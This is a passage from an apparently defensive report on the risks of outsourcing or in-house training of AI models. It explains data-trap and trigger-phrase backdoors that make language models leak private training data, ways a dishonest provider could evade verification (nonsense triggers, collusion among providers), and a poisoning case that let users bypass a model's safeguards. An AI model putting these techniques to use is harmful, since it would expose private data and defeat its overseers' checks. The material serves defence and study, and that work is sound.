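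In experiments that varied a network's size, the larger versions memorised more of the synthetic labels but were about equally good at the real task. A customer that chooses a much bigger model than it needs therefore lets the attacker hide more data in it, with little or no improvement in performance.

### Pretrained models that trap training examples

A customer can protect itself from these attacks by writing its own training code, but it may still start from a downloaded model. Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* how the publisher of such a model can tamper with its parameters so that ordinary training stores some of the customer's examples in them.

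Their basic device, which they call a data trap, is a single neuron that outputs w·x + b when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Here x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. It works as follows:

1. The attacker sets w and b so that only a few of the customer's examples will activate the neuron.
2. When an example x activates it, the training step changes b by some amount and changes w by the same amount multiplied by x.
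3. The change is large enough to switch the neuron off for all later inputs, so further training leaves it alone.
4. The attacker, who knows the original values, divides the change in w by the change in b and gets x.

The neuron switches off only if the model misclassifies the captured example. The attacker makes a misclassification likely by amplifying the neuron's signal until it overwhelms the rest of the network and the model's answer is close to a random guess. The neuron then switches off about nine times in ten with ten possible classes, and about 99 times in 100 with 101 classes. If it stays on, it keeps reacting to new examples and can ruin the model.

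Feng and Tramèr planted traps in an image model and in BERT, a widely used language model, and recovered dozens of private examples across several tasks, including some sentences almost word for word. But the image model's accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from 95.0% to 82.6%, partly because the traps took up space that the original network had used. A customer who tried two or three pretrained models would probably have picked a different one. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up the lost accuracy with a larger model, which is plausible, but they didn't build one. They also report only the runs in which the traps did not ruin the training.

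These recoveries required white-box access. With black-box access, Feng and Tramèr reconstructed an image only from a small, simple network, using just under 10,000 queries. Their work left open whether a publisher could steal data from a large model that the customer keeps on its own servers.

### Asking a language model for its training data

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, did this with language models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. In their scenario, a company downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are publicly available. It fine-tunes the model on private query-answer pairs and offers the result as a chatbot. The model's publisher can use the chatbot like anyone else, and wants to obtain the private queries. These are often the valuable part of such a dataset, because a good model can regenerate the answers.

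Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to follow a special instruction to repeat a query from its training that starts with a given word, or to apologise if there is none. The publisher can only use its own queries as examples, but the behaviour generalises, and after the company has fine-tuned the model, the same instruction makes it output the company's queries. Hardly any of the company's queries had appeared in the publisher's data, so the model wasn't just repeating what the publisher had taught it.

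The publisher doesn't know how the company's queries begin, but it can guess using common opening words from public datasets. The 50 most common covered 88.5% of the queries in one test set and 96.4% in the other. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses for each word that seemed to work, and in the best case they recovered 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word. When they assumed that the attacker knew all the opening words and how many queries began with each, they recovered 94.9%, using about 200 responses per query.

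Unlike the data traps, this backdoor did not make the model worse. A backdoored 7-billion-parameter model scored the same as a clean one on a standard test of general knowledge and slightly better at following instructions. Zhang and colleagues then tried a range of defences:

- *Asking the model for its training data before using it.* This exposed a backdoor whose instruction was in plain English. The attacker can avoid exposure by using a nonsense phrase as the instruction. With the nonsense phrase, the attacker could still extract 35.9% of the queries, while a customer asking in plain English got 6.2%, about as little as from a clean model.
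- *Fine-tuning for longer.* This made the theft easier, because the model memorised the new data more thoroughly.
- *Changing how the company trains or stores the model.* A cheaper form of fine-tuning that adjusts fewer parameters did not stop the attack, and neither did storing the finished model at lower precision.
- *Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests.* One model refused the extraction instruction more often afterwards, but the attacker could simply ask more times.
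- *Differential privacy.* Adding noise during training nearly ended the theft and also ruined the model's performance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences was satisfactory, but an appendix to their paper describes one that stopped the attack. By default, common fine-tuning software trains the model to predict the words of each query as well as those of the answer. If the company counts only errors in the answers, training does little to make the model memorise the queries. The attack was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely the best of ten attempts matched a real query. This change lowered the score from 63.5 to 14.3, below the score for a model with no backdoor under ordinary training.

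Companies should make this change, since it requires only a different setting. But it doesn't protect the answers, which Zhang and colleagues did not try to steal. If a hospital fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters, the answers contain the patients' details.

### Why homomorphic encryption is the wrong reply

Marshall and colleagues list only one mitigation for threat 8, homomorphic encryption, which they say the papers demonstrating the attack identify as effective. A hospital could encrypt its X-rays, have a training service compute on them in encrypted form, and decrypt the model that comes back. The service's staff would never see an X-ray. This does protect against a service that copies what customers upload.

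Training on encrypted data doesn't protect against malicious training code. Adding a term to the loss and making synthetic examples whose labels depend on the X-rays are both arithmetic, like the rest of training, so in principle they work just as well on encrypted numbers. The hospital would decrypt an accurate model, put it into service and never know that it contained patients' scans. Song and colleagues assume that the customer may have secured the training environment with cryptography, and their attacks still work.

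Encryption helps if everyone has agreed on the training algorithm and can inspect it. In that case, as Song and colleagues note, their attacks succeed only if someone tricks the customer into using a different algorithm. An enclave, which hides a computation from the machine's operator, likewise does not protect against malicious code running inside it. Keeping the model encrypted during use would stop a provider from reading the parameters, but the provider could still submit synthetic inputs and read the labels.

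### Defences against malicious code

Song and colleagues tell customers to demand the code and understand it, but warn that a reviewer may still miss the attack, because a malicious regulariser looks much like an honest one and adding modified examples to a training set is normal practice.

Reviewers are more likely to catch malicious code if they also inspect the data it feeds into training. In the attack that recovered 17 faces, the code added 170,000 synthetic images to about 57,000 real ones. An engineer who opened a random sample would have seen that roughly three in four were not faces. An attacker could use fewer images, or more natural-looking ones, but would then recover less or have to work harder.

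A customer with some expertise can write its own code for adding examples and defining the loss. This code is often short, and most of these attacks take place in it. The customer can also overwrite the low bits of the parameters with random noise, which destroys any data hidden there and barely reduces accuracy. This does not remove data hidden in the signs or the labels. Some of the other white-box attacks distort the overall distribution of the parameters, but to detect this the customer would have to know what distribution is usual for its model. The synthetic-label attack leaves no visible distortion.

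### What differential privacy buys

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Adding or removing one example may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. The standard method caps each example's influence on each training step and adds random noise.

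Engineers often accept a large ε because they think the privacy bound overstates what an attacker can learn from the finished model alone. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe if the starting model comes from an untrusted source. They built a starting model in which only one chosen record would strongly affect certain parameters during training. By querying the trained model, an attacker could tell whether that record had been in the training data almost as reliably as the bound allows.

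Zhang and colleagues measured how differential privacy affected a model fine-tuned with 5,000 mathematics problems. The model solved 14.0% of the test problems without differential privacy, 1.2% with ε = 4, and 4.6% with ε = 100. Training with differential privacy also took about 50% more time and memory. Extraction nearly stopped at every setting, including ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is practically worthless. A loose setting may therefore defeat a particular attack without offering much assurance against others. The experiment covered a single hard task with a small dataset, and the loss of accuracy may well be smaller elsewhere.

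Differential privacy also has to come from code the customer trusts. Malicious code could add the promised noise and then write patient records into the low bits of the model's parameters. It could also spread one patient's scan across 10,000 synthetic examples, each within the privacy limit for a single example.

### Limiting who can use the finished model

All these attacks fail if the attacker never gets access to the finished model. If a hospital's classifier serves only its own radiologists, on its own network, the company that wrote the training code cannot query it. If that company also hosts the model, it can read the parameters at any time.

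Marshall and colleagues give more useful advice for models that outsiders must be able to use, although they offer it against a different threat, the reconstruction of private data from a model's answers. They recommend strong access control, a limit on the number of queries, and rejection of inputs that don't fit the model's purpose. An input check could block a black image with one lit pixel or a nonsense phrase sent to a banking chatbot. Query limits would slow Song and colleagues' black-box attack. They help less against a backdoored language model, since a version of Zhang and colleagues' attack recovered 41.3% of the 5,000 queries from only 15,000 responses, which an attacker could collect through a few hundred accounts.

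### What has to be in-house

A customer that owns all its machines and keeps its data on site can still leak that data through the model it publishes. In-house training prevents this only if the customer's staff understand the code that handles the data and have reason to trust the model they start from.

Trust in a starting model is harder to establish than trust in code. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), which shares its main title with Feng and Tramèr's paper, suggests that publishers release checksums (hashes of their model files) and that users insist on them. Checksums would hinder a stranger who uploads an altered copy of a well-known model, but not a dishonest original publisher like the one in Zhang and colleagues' scenario. A customer with very sensitive records and no good reason to trust any publisher has to train from scratch or keep the fine-tuned model away from outsiders. For most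 organisations, the second option is much cheaper.

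## BloombergGPT and the price of training in-house

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and few companies publish enough to show how expensive. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, is an exception. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy et al., 2023) describes a language model that the company trained from scratch, partly on its unreleased archives, and includes a log of failed runs.

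### Why Bloomberg built its own model

Bloomberg wanted a model that was better at finance because most of its applications are financial. Models trained only on scientific or medical text had recently beaten much larger general ones in those fields. Wu and colleagues also wanted to keep the range of a general model, so they mixed financial text with general text. They did not give protection from a dishonest provider as a reason.

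Bloomberg kept the finished model's parameters to itself to protect the confidentiality of its training data. Attackers can extract long passages of training text from the parameters, and even a copy shared only with selected researchers might leak. Wu and colleagues also feared that people would use the model to imitate press releases and company filings.

BloombergGPT has 50.6 billion parameters. Its training data contained 709 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. FinPile is Bloomberg's name for the proprietary part of that data, shown in the first five rows of the table.

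| Source | Share of the training data |
|---|---|
| Web pages that Bloomberg collected from sites with financial content | 42.01% |
| News, mostly from other outlets | 5.31% |
| Company filings | 2.04% |
| Press releases | 1.21% |
| Bloomberg's own articles and analyses | 0.70% |
| *FinPile in total* | *51.27%* |
| The Pile, a public collection of books, papers, code and web text | 25.9% |
| C4, a public collection of web pages | 19.48% |
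| Wikipedia | 3.35% |
| *Public data in total* | *48.73%* |

More than four-fifths of FinPile is web pages that other people wrote. Much of its value to Bloomberg must come from how Bloomberg selected and cleaned the data, and from the smaller part that it bought, wrote or offers only to subscribers. About 91% of all the training data came from web pages or public datasets, so training in-house gave Bloomberg little protection against anyone able to plant text on the right websites.

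### Amazon's machines and Amazon's code

Bloomberg rented 64 machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS) through SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models. Each machine had eight A100 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, for 512 in total. Bloomberg's staff controlled the data, the training run and most of the code, so the training was in-house even though the machines were rented.

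Amazon operated the machines, so it had access to everything on them, and it also wrote part of the code. The model was too big for one GPU, so Bloomberg used a proprietary Amazon library to spread each copy over 128 GPUs. This library handled every parameter in the model, and proprietary code is usually harder for customers to inspect than open code. Amazon also had some influence over the timetable, because its platform limited how long a job could run and forced a restart after 28 days.

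There is no sign that Amazon misused any of this access. But Bloomberg depended on this one outside company to be honest both in running the machines and in helping to write the training code.

### The runs that failed

Bloomberg had to start training from scratch three times. In the first run, the team fed the model its financial documents in order of date, so that newer facts would replace older ones. After a week the model had almost stopped improving, and the team abandoned the run.

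The second run used shuffled data and went wrong after about four and a half days. The gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the parameters, began to grow steadily, and the error on held-out text jumped. Wu and colleagues tried four times to rescue the run, then abandoned it. While looking for the cause, they found that their code was wrongly pushing some parameters towards zero. As far as they knew, the practice came from the published code for BERT. The mistake was innocent, and they could not tell whether it had caused the trouble, but a malicious change might spread the same way, through code that many people copy.

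For the third run, the BloombergGPT team chose more cautious settings, and training went smoothly for about 42 days before progress stalled. They returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and tried six variations, but none helped for long. They stopped after using about 80% of the data, partly because they had nearly spent their computing budget. They could not say which of their changes had made the third run work, so another company could copy the settings but would learn less about what to do if its own run failed.

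### What the computation cost

The successful run took about 53 days on 64 machines:

53 × 24 × 64 = 81,408 machine-hours, or about 651,000 GPU-hours

*FinGPT* (2023), which proposes an open alternative to BloombergGPT, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million. That is consistent with the price of $32.77 an hour for one machine, with no long-term commitment, in ITPro's *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning*. AWS later announced cuts of up to 33% for this type of machine in *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). Holori's *ml.p4d.24xlarge* lists $25.25 an hour through SageMaker in March 2026, and its *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price* lists $21.96 for the same machine without SageMaker in July 2026.

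| Price used | Per machine-hour | Successful run only | Bloomberg's whole budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $32.77 | $2.67 million | $5.33 million |
| Through SageMaker, March 2026 | $25.25 | $2.06 million | $4.10 million |
| Without SageMaker, July 2026 | $21.96 | $1.79 million | $3.57 million |

Wu and colleagues planned to reserve about 30% of the budget for failures and restarts. The budget was running out when they stopped training, so the last column is probably the better guide to what a company should set aside.

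Long commitments lower the hourly price. ITPro gives a launch price of $11.57 per machine per hour for a three-year reservation, but 64 machines for three years would have cost about $19.5 million whether or not Bloomberg used them. Prices can also rise. According to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), AWS raised the price of reserved blocks of GPU time in July 2026, for the second time that year. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* explains that these prices follow supply and demand.

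The estimate leaves out several other costs:

- *Staff.* Nine people signed the paper. In slides for a workshop in May 2023, Wu and colleagues said that a "(relatively) small team" could build such a model if it had enough computing power. Such people are hard to hire and keep, a risk that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Building In House AI* also raises about the project.
- *Data.* Bloomberg's analysts had been collecting and curating financial documents for forty years. The team then had to strip out formatting and remove duplicates. A company without such an archive would have to buy one or do without.
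- *Testing.* The team compared ways of splitting text into tokens, experimented with ways to speed up training, and built tests from Bloomberg's own work.
- *Retraining.* BloombergGPT's data ended in July 2022. *FinGPT* warns that markets change so fast that a financial model soon goes out of date. Wu and colleagues proudly show theirs naming the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators closed in March 2023, the month the paper appeared.

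### What Bloomberg got for the money

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with BloombergGPT on the five public financial tasks that Bloomberg had used. The comparison also included small models that other researchers had trained for one task each.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
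|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence of company news is good or bad for investors | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| The same for headlines and short posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering questions that need calculation from company reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

All scores are out of 100. The last row shows the percentage of correct answers, and the others show F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false ones.

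GPT-4, a general model that Bloomberg could have rented, scored higher on four of the five financial tasks than the model Bloomberg had spent millions on. The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and did not always use the same test examples. OpenAI also does not disclose GPT-4's training data, which may have included some of these public tests. Gaps of 33 and 35 points are probably too large for different test examples to explain. Commercial models have improved a great deal since this comparison.

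The small models' results are more encouraging for anyone who wants to train in-house. They beat BloombergGPT on all five tasks and GPT-4 on two. Each had the advantage of training on many labelled examples of its task, while the large models were given at most 20 in the prompt. But an organisation with one well-defined task can often collect labelled examples too. The best system for finding names was a conditional random field, an old statistical method that a company could train from scratch on an ordinary computer. However, its score fell to 17.2 when researchers trained it on general text instead of financial agreements.

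How much capability a company loses by training its own model therefore depends on the task. The loss is large for a general assistant, but there may be none for a narrow classifier. Many sensitive models, including virus scanners and fracture detectors, are narrow classifiers.

Bloomberg has since changed course. Wayne Barlow, its head of Terminal products, says in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*, which covers an April 2026 announcement, that BloombergGPT was a research model and is "not used at all in any of our products". Those products combine commercial models, open-weight models and smaller models that Bloomberg builds itself, and run on several companies' clouds. This is only one firm, but Bloomberg had better reasons than most to persist with its own large model, including its staff of more than 400 AI engineers.

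The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal* describes how Bloomberg's new assistant, ASKB, uses the company's data. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves relevant documents and bases its answer on them. A company that works this way does not have to train a model on confidential text, which an attacker might later extract from the model's parameters. But whoever hosts the model still sees the retrieved passages, so the company has to trust that host or run an open-weight model on machines it controls.

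### Adapting an open-weight model

An organisation that needs more than a narrow classifier can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on machines it controls. Wu and colleagues trained BloombergGPT on a mix of general and specialised text from the start, but their slides list as an open question whether to do that or to train on general text first and specialise later. For most organisations, specialising later is now the obvious choice, because the open-weight model's developer has already paid for the general training.

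For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so Bloomberg's figures give an idea of how much fine-tuning would save. BloombergGPT trained on 569 billion tokens, while Bloomberg's own articles and analyses come to 4.9 billion. Fine-tuning a model of the same size on those alone would take about 700 machine-hours, or $18,000 at the 2026 SageMaker price. Fine-tuning it on everything in FinPile except the web pages, a total of 66 billion tokens, would cost about $240,000. A larger base model would cost more, and some attempts would fail, but a company can afford several failures at $18,000 each.

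The loss of capability is also smaller. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, which is less time than many organisations take to approve a new supplier. That figure describes models in general, so an organisation should test candidates on its own work. It also has to repeat the adaptation when better base models appear, or it will keep falling further behind.

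Using someone else's base model means depending on its publisher again. Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign classifier inherited a backdoor from its base model, and Zhang and colleagues' tampered base models leaked a company's private queries.

Even an honest publisher can release a compromised model if someone else has tampered with its training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a security researcher who placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its open-weight model R1 on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

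Opening the model file can also compromise the customer's computer. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A customer can prevent this by accepting only file formats that store numbers and cannot contain code, but the numbers themselves may still contain a backdoor.

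### What an in-house team has to protect

A company that trains its own models has to worry about its own staff. Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to the integrity of AI systems, alongside hostile states, terrorist groups and AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. They recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and programmes to detect insider threats. These recommendations are meant for developers of the most advanced models, and a hospital with one classifier does not need all of them. It should still prevent any employee from changing the training data or code without a colleague's review.

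In-house teams also depend on a lot of software written by strangers. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. Together with everything they rely on, these projects amounted to 11,508 software packages and about 392 million lines of code, which would take one person roughly 200 working years to read at a thousand lines an hour. The set also covers collecting data and running finished models, so a team that only trains models would use less code, but still far more than it could read. Attackers have already exploited this dependence, for instance by publishing a malicious release of the popular LiteLLM package in 2026.

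The training systems themselves are attractive targets. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, reports on exercises by IBM's X-Force Red, a team that clients hire to attack their systems. The attackers found several kinds of exposure:

- Data scientists had left passwords for other systems in their notebooks, the interactive documents in which they write and run training code.
- The machines that ran the training held more passwords, the training code and sometimes the training data.
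- Some training systems fetched and ran the latest code automatically, so anyone who could edit that code could take over the machine.
- An intruder with access to the store of finished models could copy a model or replace it with an altered one.

An organisation that had kept its training away from every outside provider could lose its data and its model through any of these openings.

### The case for a large cloud company

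A large cloud company may well protect machines better than its customers can. It can spread the cost of specialist security staff, constant monitoring and guarded buildings over many customers. A hospital that buys its own GPUs has to arrange all of this itself, for only a few machines.

Hawkins's exercises give this argument some support. Several took place on SageMaker or Microsoft's equivalent, Azure ML, and in each the attackers got in without needing a flaw in the platform. They used valid credentials obtained from the customer, for example through phishing, from shared folders or from public code repositories. A customer that loses its passwords in the cloud would probably lose them in its own building too, where it would also have to secure the hardware. However, these were exercises with a few clients, and they do not show how often real attackers break into rented machines compared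 with owned ones.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a general trade-off in which rented infrastructure is less work to operate but makes the customer more dependent on outsiders. A skilled cloud provider makes a company safer if its main worry is thieves, but the provider's skill is no protection against the provider itself. A company may have reason to distrust its provider, perhaps because they compete or because a foreign government could compel the provider to hand over data.

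The argument supports renting machines much more strongly than it supports outsourcing training. A hospital that rents machines but has its own staff control the training still gets most of the security benefit.

### Deciding model by model

An organisation should decide model by model whether to train in-house, because a hospital might need to do so for its fracture classifier but not for its canteen menu planner. Four questions cover most of what it needs to consider for each model.

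1. *How confidential is the training data?* If a leak would break the law or cause serious harm, the organisation should not hand the data to a managed training service without technical protection. Public data gives no such reason to train in-house.
2. *How much harm could a hidden backdoor do?* If the harm would be serious, an outsider should not control the training, even when all the data is public. Where the task is narrow enough, training from scratch also removes the dependence on a base model's publisher.
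3. *How much capability would it lose?* The organisation can measure this by testing a commercial model, an adapted open-weight model and a small specialised model on the same held-out examples from its own work. Where the small model does as well as the others, in-house training costs little. Where it does much worse, the errors may themselves cause harm. A weak fracture classifier that misses broken bones every week could hurt more patients than a remote chance of sabotage.
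4. *Can it secure the work?* It needs people who can manage passwords, review changes to the training code and keep the software up to date. An organisation that can do this but cannot run a data centre should rent machines.

The hardest case is an organisation that has confidential data and a dangerous application but no staff who can secure the training. If it trains in-house, it avoids a provider that might be dishonest but leaves its data and model open to anyone who finds a password. It would do better to hire those staff first, or to choose a less sensitive project until it can.

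## Outsourcing the computation and checking it

An organisation that cannot train a sensitive model itself may still be able to check whether the provider trained it as agreed. It has to check the computation, because testing the finished model can't rule out a backdoor. Anyone with the same data, code and starting parameters can repeat a training step and compare the result. However, repeating every step takes as much computation as training the model, and two computers that run the same step correctly seldom get exactly the same answer.

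### Sending the same steps to several providers

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for customers with very little computing power to check for backdoors. The customer hires several cloud companies. One, the primary provider, trains the model, and the others occasionally repeat part of its work. A provider that plants a backdoor trains the model on two tasks, the customer's and its own, so its model should differ from those of providers that train only on the customer's task.

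1. The customer chooses the data, the architecture, the starting parameters and the settings, and divides the training into stretches of *k* steps.
2. The primary provider trains for one stretch and returns the parameters. The customer sends them back for the next stretch, so each one begins from a known point.
3. For *m* of the stretches, the customer also sends the same job to the other *n* − 1 providers.
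4. It measures the distance between every pair of returned models.
5. It looks for the group of distances that lie closest together. These should be the distances between honest providers.
6. It accepts the primary provider's work if enough of that provider's distances fit into the group.

Models from honest providers differ because each provider shuffles the data and makes random changes to the images, a normal way to get more out of a training set. Rounding also varies slightly between hardware and software. These differences build up with every step, so the customer has to keep each stretch of training fairly short. In the main experiments, a stretch was five passes through the data.

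The customer could measure distance by comparing parameters, but a dishonest provider can defeat this by making very small updates, which leave its parameters close to the shared starting point. Jia and colleagues therefore compare the models' behaviour. Their preferred measure, Zest, hides different parts of a few reference images and records how each model's answers change. Two models are close if the same parts of the images affect both models' answers.

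### A small example

Suppose a customer hires five providers and assumes that at least three are honest. A, B and C are honest, while D and E each plant a different backdoor. The customer doesn't know this and sees only the distances, which are invented here:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| B | | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| C | | | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| D | | | | 9.5 |

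Three honest providers form three pairs, so the customer sorts the ten distances and finds the three consecutive values with the smallest spread, which are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. An honest primary provider should have two distances in this range, one to each of the other honest providers. A has 1.0 and 1.2, so the customer accepts its work. D's two smallest distances are 3.9 and 4.3, so the customer rejects its work.

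With more providers, the customer uses a statistical test instead of judging by eye. The test estimates how often two sets of distances would differ this much if both came from honest training, and the customer rejects the provider if the estimate is below 1%. The customer therefore doesn't need to know in advance how far apart honest models usually are.

The test needs about six honest providers to work well. In the example above, it would compare two distances with three, and with so few values the probability can't fall below 20%, however far apart the sets are. For small groups, Jia and colleagues used a simpler outlier rule. It made no mistakes in their trial, but they admit its cut-off was arbitrary.

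### The experiment with eight cheats

The main experiment had 16 simulated providers. Eight trained honestly, and the other eight each used a different backdoor attack, with triggers ranging from a white square in a corner to a warping of the whole image too slight for people to notice. The models were image classifiers for everyday objects and for traffic signs. Jia and colleagues ran the test 15 times with different settings, and 239 of the 240 verdicts were correct.

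This is the source of the headline figure of 99.6%, which the paper's abstract describes as the share of malicious providers identified. The detailed results suggest that the test did slightly better. It caught all 120 dishonest providers, and its only error was accusing an honest provider early in training. A cut-off of 0.1% would have avoided the error, though a better cut-off is easy to find after seeing the results.

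The test also detected backdoored models from providers that knew how it worked. These providers trained their models to imitate a clean model on partly hidden images, and some knew exactly which reference images the customer would use. This brought their models closer to the honest ones, but never close enough to pass. The customer can accidentally weaken the test, though. With training steps ten times larger, the honest models spread out so much that the method could no longer find their group.

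All 16 providers were machines run by one research team. Real cloud companies use different chips and software, so their honest results may differ more than these did. The method has also had little testing on language. It correctly sorted three honest and two dishonest providers that trained BERT to classify news articles. However, Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable measure for models that generate text.

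### What the repetition costs

Apart from the small cost of comparing the models, the method adds this many training steps:

extra steps = *m* × *k* × (*n* − 1)

One of the paper's examples has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. A customer who uses five providers and checks nine stretches pays for 9 × 2,000 × 4 = 72,000 extra steps on a run of 90,000, or 80% more. If the original training cost $500, the check costs about $400. Checking every stretch would cost $2,000.

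If the customer checks nine of the 45 stretches, a provider that cheated in only one would have a four-in-five chance of escaping detection. But a backdoor planted that briefly tends to fade as honest training continues, so the provider would probably have to reinforce it. If it cheated in ten stretches, the customer would have a 92% chance of checking at least one of them.

The method also reduces confidentiality, because every provider that repeats a stretch of the training receives training data. A hospital that used it for X-rays would give patients' scans to five companies instead of one. The method suits a model whose data is public but whose failure would be dangerous, such as a virus scanner.

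### When the providers collude

The method assumes that dishonest providers don't work together. In the example, suppose C is also dishonest, and C, D and E all return the same backdoored model. The three distances between them are zero, so they form the tightest group, and the customer concludes that A and B cheated. Two colluders could not do this, because they form only one pair.

Jia and colleagues tested a milder case, in which three providers each did the same job five times and the dishonest one returned the same backdoored model every time. The method still caught the dishonest provider, although five of the customer's 15 models had the same backdoor. The researchers expect the method to make many errors once there are as many colluders as honest providers.

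Providers can also return the same bad model without conspiring. Two may rent machines from the same cloud company, or all may run the same compromised training library. If the customer's data or base model already contains a backdoor, honest providers will reproduce it and their results will match.

### Logs that someone can replay

A customer with only one provider can ask it to keep a log detailed enough for someone to repeat the training later. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes how. The trainer regularly saves the model's parameters and records the settings and examples used between saves. A checker loads a saved copy, repeats the recorded steps, and sees whether the result is close enough to the next saved copy. To reduce the work, the checker repeats only the steps that changed the parameters most.

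Proof-of-learning was meant to let a company show that it had trained a model, for instance in a dispute over theft. Its designers argued that forging a training log would take as much computation as training honestly. Other researchers soon forged logs with less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), several of the original designers presented attacks that needed even less computation and worked across different settings of the check. The attacks exploited the tolerance that the checker must allow for honest differences. The team concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

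A provider may be able to plant a backdoor without forging any records. If it trains the model on doctored X-rays and keeps an accurate log, the log will replay perfectly. The replay shows that the recorded data produced the model, but the customer also needs to know that the recorded data was its own.

### Fixing the data before the run

Suppose an employee of the provider adds 250 doctored X-rays to the hospital's folder, trains the model and then deletes them. If the provider hashes the folder after the run, the hashes will match those of the hospital's files. The hospital needs to hash its files before it uploads them and keep the list. Every file in the recorded training batches must then match an entry on that list, and someone must recompute enough of the run to show that those batches produced the model. If the employee leaves the doctored images out of the record, the recomputed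 parameters won't match the model's.

For this reason, in the auditing system from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the customer hashes the dataset before training. The hash protects the data only from that moment on.

The record must also fix the order of the data. Jia and colleagues point to earlier research in which attackers planted a backdoor using only clean examples, by choosing their order in training. A customer can prevent this by generating the order from a random number that the provider didn't choose. If the customer also supplies the starting parameters, the provider can't hide a pattern in them the way it does in Goldwasser and colleagues' random-features backdoor.

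### Auditing a model the customer never sees

Many companies fine-tune a proprietary model through its owner's interface and never receive the parameters, so they can't replay a log themselves. AFTUNE, an auditing system that Jin and colleagues built for this case, replays the log inside an enclave on the provider's side.

AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. During training, the provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer chooses some blocks to check. The enclave loads the saved values, confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the calculation. It then reports whether the results agree, without releasing any parameters.

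The provider calculates the hashes itself, but it has to send them before it knows which blocks the customer will choose. It also can't adjust one block in isolation, because each block's output is the next block's input. Jin and colleagues recommend that the customer start checking only after training has finished, so that the provider can't learn from the customer's early choices.

In tests on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B (14 billion), AFTUNE made training between 11% and 36% longer, depending on the model and the size of the blocks. For the smaller model, the saved values took up at least 131 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. A hospital that fine-tuned that model on 100,000 discharge letters would need at least about 6.4 terabytes of storage, if the letters were as long as the test examples.

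The chance of catching a provider depends on how many blocks it has to alter. If it skips half the training steps to save money, checking 5% of the blocks exposes it 99.3% of the time. Poisoned data is harder to find with random checks. When a tenth of the examples were poisoned, checking 20% of the blocks at random caught the provider only 35.9% of the time. Checking 10% of the blocks, all chosen from those where data enters the model, raised this to 97.8%. Data enters the model in about one block in nine, so these checks covered most of those blocks.

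A careful attacker would use fewer examples. With batches of 16 and four steps to a block, the 250 doctored X-rays would fit into four blocks. The hospital would have a 34% chance of catching them if it checked a tenth of the input blocks at random, and a 94% chance if it checked half. Since there are relatively few input blocks, it should check them all.

A provider could still edit the parameters directly in a single block, and only a complete check is certain to catch this. For one configuration of the 8-billion-parameter model, I estimate from the published figures that a complete check would take nearly two hours of enclave time (144 blocks at 48 seconds each) for 76 seconds of training.

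 Several enclaves can share this work, and none of them needs a GPU.

A provider could also train the model faithfully and then answer the customer's queries with a different one. AFTUNE can check individual answers in the same way, but only if the calculation is precise enough. Ordinary rounding differences were large enough to hide malicious changes in bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in AI, but not in the more precise float32.

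The customer still has to trust the enclave and the publisher of the base model. If the provider hands over the parameters, the customer can repeat the blocks on machines it chooses and doesn't need the provider's enclave.

### Proofs that reveal nothing

A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that lets anyone check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. A provider could use one to prove that it had followed the agreed training procedure, and the customer would not need to trust the provider's hardware or repeat any of the training.

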